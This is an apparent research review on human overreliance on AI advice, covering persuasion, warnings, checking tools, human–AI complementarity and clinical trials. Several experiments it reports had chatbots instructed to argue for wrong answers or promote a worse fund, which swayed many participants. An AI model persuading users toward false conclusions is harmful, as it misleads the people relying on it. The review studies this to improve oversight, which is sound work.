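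Being able to choose well without advice did not seem to protect investors from bad advice. Among those for whom Fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted Fund A. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many of these investors may have just looked for the lower management fee, which happened to lead them to the right fund. If so, the chatbot's advice led them to abandon a rule of thumb rather than a conclusion they had worked out.

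It isn't clear why the chatbot persuaded more people than lay advisors did. Both mostly gave reasons to do with fees, and most investors sent only one message in either case. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the transcripts for persuasiveness without showing who had written them. It gave the chatbot an average of 6.22 out of 9 and the human advisors 4.73, and these ratings accounted for much of the difference in how often investors followed the advice. But the chatbot also ran on GPT-5 mini, and the model may rate text in its own style more highly.

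Some of the effect of AI advice may come from labeling it as AI advice. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, often at other people's expense. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023) describes the game the team had planned, in which one player decides whether to hand money to a partner. The money triples, and the partner either returns half or keeps it all. The first player gets advice once, supposedly from an expert or an AI, based on the partner's past behavior.

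The researchers planned to treat following counterintuitive advice as a sign of overtrust, because nobody can know beforehand what a partner will do. This is a looser standard than requiring that people follow an answer known to be wrong. The evidence on labels is also mixed, since people in the face experiment agreed with predictions about equally often whether they were labelled as AI or human.

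### Reasons and bare answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared answers given alone with conversations in which a model argued for its answer. Students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received AI advice on five of them. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the advice was always wrong, and the last of the five questions was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

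Some students saw one line presenting a wrong answer as correct, and 17% of them switched to it. Others discussed the question for up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to persuade them, and 42% of them switched. In this experiment, reasons made wrong answers considerably more convincing. The rate is probably lower in everyday use, because an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to defend a false answer and might give way when a user objects.

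Jones and colleagues compared the model with human persuaders in a fourth experiment. Participants sided with the model 83% of the time and with people 65% of the time, a gap similar to the one between chatbots and lay advisors in the fund experiment.

### Was following the chatbot a reasonable bet?

The obvious objection to these experiments is that the chatbots were wrong far more often than the ones people normally use. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues in which people solved 38% of 150 puzzles with tempting wrong answers and ChatGPT-4 solved 96%. Someone who expected similar accuracy from Shaw and Nave's chatbot had a good reason to follow it.

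People in Shaw and Nave's experiments usually did better with a chatbot than without one, averaged over its right and wrong answers, even though it was wrong half the time.

| | Solved without the chatbot | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 51.3% |
| Study 2, no deadline | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, deadline | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

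Only the people who received pay and feedback gained nothing, because they could solve more than half the puzzles themselves. If people behaved as they did in Study 1, any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised their scores.

Consulting a chatbot that is right 96% of the time would help people far more often than it would hurt them. Over 100 consultations, people who behaved as in Study 1 would gain about 44 right answers they would not have found alone. The chatbot would be wrong four times, and they would follow it about three of those times, losing about one answer they would have got right alone. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender isn't inherently irrational and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal.

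The experiments were better suited to measuring how people respond to wrong answers than how often wrong answers occur. Participants in Study 1 accepted 93% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so they distinguished poorly between the two, even though checking an answer to these puzzles can take seconds. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, a person can reject the tempting answer of 10 cents for the ball by adding it to the $1.10 the bat would then cost, which gives $1.20 instead of the stated total of $1.10. Under the rule that the loss a check prevents should outweigh the effort it takes, such a quick check could be worth making even with a good chatbot, for anyone who knows how to do it. It is unknown whether people would still accept about 80% of wrong answers from a system that was nearly always right. They might accept more, since they would have less reason to check.

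Participants also had little to lose. In the fund experiment, the fees and odds imply that choosing the worse fund cost participants about 4 pence on average if they invested 45 units, and about 6 pence if they invested 100. They may not have thought that saving this much was worth doing even two multiplications. Pay and feedback roughly doubled how often people rejected wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's third study, so the rates from unpaid participants probably overstate how often people would follow errors when more is at stake. But the paid participants still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers, and none of these experiments tested stakes as high as losing a job or a patient.

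Another objection is that people had no chance to learn how reliable the chatbot was. Jones and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.5 give each participant either four right answers or four wrong ones before the final question. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% of those with the previously reliable chatbot followed its wrong answer to the final question, compared with 21% of those with the previously unreliable one. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which do not differ significantly. People trusted the chatbot from the start, rather than coming to trust it as it proved reliable, and trusted it less only when they saw that it was wrong.

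People can learn from a chatbot's errors, but they need somebody to point the errors out. Shaw and Nave's paid participants also got feedback, but because their chatbot was right or wrong at random, they couldn't use its record to predict which answer to reject next. Outside a laboratory, a user may not find out that financial advice was bad until months later, if ever.

Even without feedback, people showed some ability to tell when the chatbot was wrong. Jones and colleagues examined the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the chatbot had a track record. On questions about which participants had been very confident, those who disagreed with the chatbot changed their minds to agree with it 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions they had been least sure of, which are the kind people are most likely to want a chatbot for,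 it was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right.

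## Experiments on getting people to check

Researchers have used explanations, source links, warnings and enforced delays to try to get people to check AI outputs. They usually count a method as successful if people accept fewer wrong outputs. But this can happen either because people get better at recognising wrong outputs or because they become more reluctant to accept any output.

Suppose a person accepts 95% of a system's right outputs and 80% of its wrong ones. After some remedy, she accepts 80% of the right ones and 52% of the wrong ones. Her overreliance has fallen by about a third, but she is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

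The measure d′, which appeared in the experiments on faces and funds, separates the two changes. Imagine that each output gives her an impression of how right it seems, and that she accepts every output above a certain cutoff. Right outputs seem better on average, but some wrong ones seem good too. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. If she raises her cutoff, she rejects more outputs of both kinds, but the distance stays the same. The formula is:

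d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Her d′ is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80 before the remedy and 0.84 − 0.05 = 0.79 after it. At that level, if she compared a right output with a wrong one, the right one would seem better about 71% of the time, compared with 50% at a d′ of zero.

Whether such a remedy helps depends on how often the system is right. If 80 of its 100 outputs are right, a user correctly accepts or rejects 80 of them without the remedy and about 74 with it. If 50 are right, her score rises from about 58 to 64. The remedy lowers her score once the system is right more than about 65% of the time. An experimenter who makes half the outputs wrong could therefore report an improvement from a remedy that would make users' judgments worse with a more accurate system.

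### Explanations and sources

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge an AI's recommendations. According to *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the study found that explanations can make people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, without improving the joint performance of the person and the AI.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed some of Bansal and colleagues' data together with studies of hotel reviews and skin cancer. They found no clear overall improvement in discrimination across more than 50,000 decisions and 16 versions of AI advice with explanations.

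Vasconcelos and colleagues replied in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so explanations help when they make checking easier. Their participants solved mazes with simulated AI advice. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), their five studies, with 731 people, showed that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task oneself. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong predictions, which could also fall if people became more reluctant to accept any prediction. But a route through a maze is easy to test, so it seems more likely that people got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

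This fits the rule for when a check is worth its cost. The council officer's £20 check wasn't worth making because it would prevent only £16 of losses. A link to the exact row of the census table might cut the cost to £5, in which case she should check. Three fluent paragraphs about the housing market would not reduce the cost.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments with language models. It reports that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while people rely less on wrong answers that come with sources or contain noticeable inconsistencies.

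But people may not have used the sources to check anything. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out that people in one such experiment clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. They suggest that the credibility of the linked sites may have mattered more than their content. If so, a link to a respectable site could also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

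Warren, Shklovski and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the answer. They showed 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI's verdict on whether it was true, the AI's stated certainty, and two documents they could click to open. Some participants also saw reasons for the verdict, and others saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Everyone then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. All but three people opened at least one document.

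Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. But 83% of the group without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with them. People who had explanations seem to have done about as well with less reading. Since every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. After early participants read the evidence and ignored the AI, the researchers had stopped asking whether each claim was true and instead asked whether to use the AI's verdict, which may have encouraged people to examine it.

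### Saying how sure the system is

A system can also state how confident it is in an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a wrong answer, such as advice to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight. Most participants also saw a confidence label, a percentage or a set of source icons.

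Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. The confidence indicators had small effects on trust, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. High and low confidence both appeared with right and wrong answers, so the indicators could not have helped anyone tell the two apart. A better test of their value would use accurate confidence ratings and require people to make a decision.

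The same researchers interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what "85% confidence" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One woman said that if the AI was very confident, she would assume it had double-checked, so she wouldn't need to.

Highlighting the uncertain parts of an output can also make people too cautious. Warren, Eser and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

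### Deciding before seeing the answer

In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt automatic acceptance, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Their participants made decisions about nutrition with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But in a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing measures failed, particularly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking.

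In the first experiment of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. They saw the AI's verdict automatically on half the pairs and could ask for it on the rest. They asked for it on 27% of those pairs, and followed it more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically.

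In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict, but on half the pairs they saw a score for how similar the faces were only if they asked for it. They asked 13% of the time, and followed the verdict less often when they did. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people request a verdict when they are undecided and a score when they already doubt the verdict. Neither arrangement significantly changed overall accuracy.

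In one condition of the third experiment, which had 86 participants, people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. The published rates imply that they then switched to the AI's verdict about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but leads to underreliance.

Part of that apparent reduction comes from the choice of cases to count. When people answered first, they saw advice only on pairs where they had already disagreed with it. Over all the pairs, they agreed with 96% of the AI's right verdicts and 38% of its wrong ones, compared with 94% and 28% when the verdict appeared immediately. In about two-thirds of the cases where people who answered first agreed with a wrong verdict, they had already made the same mistake themselves, so nothing prompted them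 to reconsider. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at about 93% with delayed advice and 92% with immediate advice.

Berger and colleagues propose hiding the AI's answer from people while they decide. A person and an AI answer separately, and if both give the same answer, it stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also works without AI advice, breaks the tie. This checks the AI's answer against independent human judgment, even if nobody examines the AI's reasoning.

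They simulated this procedure with ten existing datasets, containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. It beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | AI right | AI wrong | d′, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person saw the advice and adopted it | 34% | 20% | 0.43 |
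| Second person, without advice, sided with the AI | 71% | 53% | 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ordinary advice to people being poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and reluctant to change their minds. By these averages, the second person was hardly better at telling them apart but sided with the AI far more often. Since the AI was right in about three-fifths of the disagreements, most of the gain seems to have come from overcoming reluctance. Making people warier of AI would have worsened the results in these tasks.

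### Where to look and what to do

An AI system can also point out that a decision is important without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI showed the player the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In other games, it only marked such moments as important (an "attention signal"). Players also completed games without help.

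Both signals improved play compared with no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players then took longer and made more mistakes on later moves. They played these moves better after attention signals. An attention signal gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of an action signal, but gave weaker players less.

Poulidis and colleagues think action signals disrupted players' concentration and reduced their effort. Another possibility is that the AI's moves led players into positions they would not have chosen and did not understand.

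This experiment shows that people can benefit from being told which decisions need thought. It can't show whether they got better at rejecting wrong advice, because the advice was highly accurate and an attention signal gives no answer to reject. To give such a signal outside chess, a system would need to recognise the important decisions, and a chatbot may not mark an error it hasn't detected.

### Warnings about errors

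A warning is much easier to add than a new way of working. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to diagnose an imaginary disease by judging which of two colours was more common in a tissue sample. An AI's recommendation appeared beside each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples with a particular mix of colours and right on the other 50.

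The first experiment involved 175 students. Those who had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read neither. Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant, and only in the second half of the trials with AI.

Knowing the error rate does not seem to explain the benefit. Students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than the estimates of either other group. They still followed its wrong recommendations more often than the other groups did.

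In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes reduced these errors from about 30% to 17%. When Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 243 people, the same warning had no significant effect while the AI was on. The error rate on those samples was 32% for people who saw the warning, 35% for those who didn't, and 4% for people working without the AI. The warning may still have helped, because after the researchers turned the AI off, only the unwarned group continued to make significantly more errors than people who had never used it.

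The familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes was no more effective. In a study of medical students that Blanchard and colleagues describe, it did not change how often the students took diagnostic advice. More specific information looks more promising. In another experiment, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three kinds of task. With a warning that a chatbot often gets figures wrong for cities with new boundaries, the officer would know which numbers to look up.

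### Verification buttons and friendly chatbots

Developers can also put a checking tool next to an answer. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested one with 477 people, who each asked a health chatbot a question and received false information. The chatbot was either more or less conversational. Participants saw a warning icon, a verification button they had to press, a verification button they could choose to press, or none of these.

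McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trusted the more conversational chatbot more, though some of its claims were absurd, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, which nearly half did when they had the choice.

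People who chose to press the button may already have been more sceptical. The required button avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to it. But every answer was false, so the experiment can't distinguish better judgment from general distrust. Liao and Sundar would need to include true answers to find out whether checking also lowers trust in those.

Even a good checking tool may mainly attract people who already check. Yazan (2026) found that people continued to rely on chatbot answers when they could search the web. Whether they verified an answer depended mainly on their existing views, such as prior trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. A warm conversational style also increased agreement with wrong answers.

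### Questions before the answer

Chatbots increasingly ask users what they want before answering. Zheng and colleagues tested whether this affects how carefully people read the response. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, with a list of firm requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. One of the three responses met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

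People who had answered questions reviewed each response for an average of 55 seconds, against 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted more of the correct responses unchanged (76% against 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% against 39%). They may have accepted more correct responses because the questions had made the responses more personal, not because they were careless. Some people may also have rejected a correct response because they wanted a different option.

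People also accepted flawed responses more often when the error was in a part that the chatbot's questions had covered (60%) than when it was in another part (43%). For example, the chatbot might ask whether someone wanted to install a lock herself, follow her preference, and then recommend a lock that would arrive after her deadline. People seem to have assumed that because the chatbot had paid attention to their preferences, it had handled the rest of that part correctly.

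People could find these errors by reading the list beside the response. In a pilot study with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the linked source. The main study therefore used broken requirements, which were easier to catch.

### Better judgment or a different cutoff

Several of the studies report enough data to calculate d′ with and without the remedy. The values are rough because they come from group averages, and the tasks differ too much to compare rows. For the tissue samples, the correct recommendations are those on samples with the reverse mix of colours, which were about as difficult as the samples the AI got wrong.

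| Remedy | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues) | 73% → 76% | 36% → 39% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Reasons for uncertainty (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues) | 73% → 71% | 36% → 32% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Answering before any advice (Kokje and colleagues) | 94% → 96% | 28% → 38% | 2.1 → 2.0 |
| "20% wrong" (Vicente and Matute) | 95% → 93% | 29% → 13% | 2.2 → 2.6 |
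| General warning (Vicente and Matute) | 94% → 94% | 30% → 17% | 2.1 → 2.5 |
| General warning, repeated (Vicente and Matute) | 97% → 95% | 35% → 32% | 2.3 → 2.1 |
| Clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) | 61% → 76% | 39% → 52% | 0.6 → 0.7 |

The first two warnings are the only remedies in the table that noticeably improved discrimination. By the same calculation, pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third study raised d′ from about 0.3 to 1.2. In both cases, many people could find the error themselves if they looked. A warning or a payment gives people a reason to check, but not the knowledge they need to do so. If someone can't judge the answers at all, a warning can only lead them to reject more of them, including correct ones.

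Sources and explanations that make checking easier could help such a person, and the maze experiments suggest they do. In an experiment that Warren, Eser and colleagues cite, highlighting uncertain passages made people more reluctant to accept the output. But clarifying questions made people more willing to accept whatever came next.

People don't necessarily prefer the measures that help them. Zheng and colleagues note that measures that make people deliberate can reduce overreliance even though users rate them less favourably. Their participants were more satisfied with the chatbot that asked questions, although they accepted more of its errors. In a car-choice experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, people found searching with a language model more satisfying even when it led to less accurate decisions. A company that chose its designs by user satisfaction could therefore discourage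 its customers from checking.

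## Trials with professionals, and whether the pair beats its parts

A hospital that buys an AI system for its radiologists hopes for complementarity, meaning that a radiologist and the system together produce better readings than either would alone. This is a harder standard to meet than helping the radiologist, who can improve a great deal with the system's advice and still do worse than the system alone.

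### How often the person has to be right

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system separately decide whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. The radiologist is right on 70, the system is right on 80, and both are wrong on 10.

| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| System wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The radiologist and the system disagree on 30 scans, and the system is right on 20 of those. If she always chose the right answer when they disagreed, the pair would be right on 90 scans. If she always accepted the system's answer, the pair would be right on 80, and if she tossed a coin for each disagreement, it would average 75. To beat 80, she has to choose the right answer in more than two thirds of the disagreements.

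More generally, let u be the share of cases on which only the system is right and v the share on which only the person is right. If she accepts a share a of the system's answers in the first group and rejects a share b of them in the second, the pair beats the system when

v × b > u × (1 − a)

The left side is what she gains by catching the system's errors, and the right side is what she loses by overruling it when it is right. If she wrongly overrules it on 3 of the 20 scans, she has to catch at least 4 of the 10 errors.

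The result depends heavily on whether the radiologist and the system make the same mistakes. If she were also wrong on all 20 scans that the system gets wrong, they would disagree on only 10 scans, and the system would be right on all 10. The pair could not score more than 80, however well she chose between their answers.

A better system is also harder for the pair to beat. Suppose that, of 100 scans, the system is right on 95, the radiologist is right on 85, and both are wrong on 3. Then she alone is right on 2 scans, and the system alone is right on 12. For the pair to beat the system, she has to resolve at least 13 of these 14 disagreements correctly, and she can add at most two percentage points.

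In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People therefore had to resolve more than 62% of disagreements correctly to beat the AI. They resolved about 52% correctly, because they adopted only 34% of the right advice, though they resisted 80% of the wrong advice. By these averages, advice raised their accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points but left them about 3.5 points below the AI.

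### What happens on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Human–AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

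Human–AI pairs did worse than the stronger partner alone mainly in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, pairs did better than the stronger partner (g = 0.19). That gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creation tasks a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

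Pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was better at the task (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One study in the analysis used the same layout for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time and pairs 69%. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time and pairs 90%.

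If people and the AI erred independently, those scores imply that when only one was right, the pair chose the correct answer about 60% of the time for reviews and 86% for birds. To beat the stronger partner, the pair needed about 69% for reviews and 61% for birds. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

Reluctance to change one's mind could produce part of the same pattern. In the example of the 100 scans, a radiologist who accepted and rejected advice at the rates Berger and colleagues found would leave the pair about 5 points below the system. If the scores were swapped, so that the radiologist got 80 right and the system 70, the same behaviour would leave the pair only about half a point below her own score. Reluctance therefore lowers the pair's score noticeably only when the AI is stronger.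 But it can't explain why pairs beat both partners on the bird pictures.

Most of these experiments used older systems that classified or predicted. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read studies, and by late October 2026 they had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments).

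The second figure comes from only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten also measured the AI alone. Most research on generative AI therefore can't show whether a pair achieved complementarity. The earlier split between tasks may partly reflect how strong the AI was relative to people. In the update, AI alone beat people by a wide margin in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally in creation tasks. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but these comparisons were exploratory, and studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

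### Radiologists and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what trained people do when the system is wrong, which an average over hundreds of experiments doesn't show. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

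| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | All 40 scans, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column rests on the assumption that the first column's figures also hold for the 28 later scans with right suggestions. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced radiologists did about as well. All three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience seems to have made readers better at recognising wrong suggestions without making them warier of all suggestions.

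According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparison with readings done without AI. We can't tell how many of the 12 scans these radiologists would have misjudged anyway.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did make that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had so few readers that one person who accepted the AI's marks unusually often or unusually rarely could change the results.

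A system can also mislead by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study in which the typical share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that automation bias is partly a matter of attention, so even a reader able to recognise a cancer may not look at it long enough to do so.

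### Physicians with a chatbot

Medical trials with language models have used written cases, for which physicians propose diagnoses and give reasons. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources. Graders, who didn't know which physicians had GPT-4, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

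Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model, whereas the physicians had to write their own, so better instructions may explain some of the gap. Empty boxes also scored no points, which favours a system that can fill every box quickly. Even so, the physicians gained almost nothing from access to much better answers.

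*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The system gave its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's, and criticised both. Some of the 70 physicians saw its analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85%. Those who saw it afterwards scored 75% on their own and 82% with the AI's help. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with its help.

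That is a clear gain for the physicians, and it suggests that the design of the conversation matters. But the pairs did not beat the AI, so the result isn't complementarity. The physicians also influenced the AI. When they entered their diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of them in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A system that repeats a physician's diagnoses will share more of her errors, which leaves fewer disagreements for her to learn from.

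A later trial by Goh and colleagues tested decisions about patients' care rather than diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions, though they took longer and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested a more recent model in an expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025). In April 2026, 101 general physicians each wrote plans for six patients, using cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. They had no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and could use any tool for the other two. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm they might do, and physicians scored higher when their plans included the useful actions and left out the harmful ones.

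AI improved the physicians' plans, but the plans still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some physicians never used the chatbot they had, and those who used AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it. They also left out many appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's responses to their messages.

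The two-thirds rule for choosing between answers doesn't apply to such a plan, because it can include suggestions from both the physician and the AI. The physicians seem to have relied on the AI too little, and they would have scored higher by adding all of its suggestions without judging any. But the ratings covered only medical harm to the patient, so a plan lost no points for the cost of an unnecessary test. The scoring program also counted an action as missing if a physician implied it without writing it down, so some apparent omissions may just be brevity.

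Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone. Some physicians have begun to question whether human review is always a safeguard. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a JAMA article that raises the possibility that supervision sometimes makes an AI system's results less accurate.

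### When the chatbot is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run in Pakistan in 2025, that, unlike those above, planted errors in the AI's advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

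Physicians offered unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those offered a set with flaws in three cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it lost nothing, those who did lost around 40 points on the flawed cases.

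That loss is larger than the harm done by wrong advice, because the comparison group had good advice. If physicians scored 75% alone, 90% with good advice and 60% with bad advice, the difference between the two advised groups would be 30 points, but bad advice would have lowered accuracy by only 15 points compared with having no AI. Another study does suggest that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated diagnosis task in which 223 health professionals who received wrong recommendations became significantly less accurate than their baseline.

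The course on AI didn't prevent these errors, and the trial had no untrained group to show whether it reduced them. More specific help seems to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

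### Consultants and recruiters

In the best-known field experiment outside medicine, from 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had GPT-4. On product-development work that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better results. The researchers also chose a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and on that problem consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

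These mistakes were more natural than the errors in the mammography study because the model made them itself, though the researchers had still chosen the problem to produce them. The consultants could not easily tell whether a task was within the model's abilities. GPT-4's particular weaknesses are now in the past, but users of newer models have the same difficulty whenever the models' failures are hard to predict.

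A better system may make people less careful. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which recruiters became careless when they had better AI. Taking less care may be reasonable when errors are rare, but it makes complementarity less likely because the person catches fewer of the errors that remain.

### Does expertise protect?

The radiology studies give the best evidence that expertise helps people catch errors. When the AI suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers got more than twice as many mammograms right as inexperienced readers. False alarms about aneurysms didn't change how many scans the very experienced readers called unremarkable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often.

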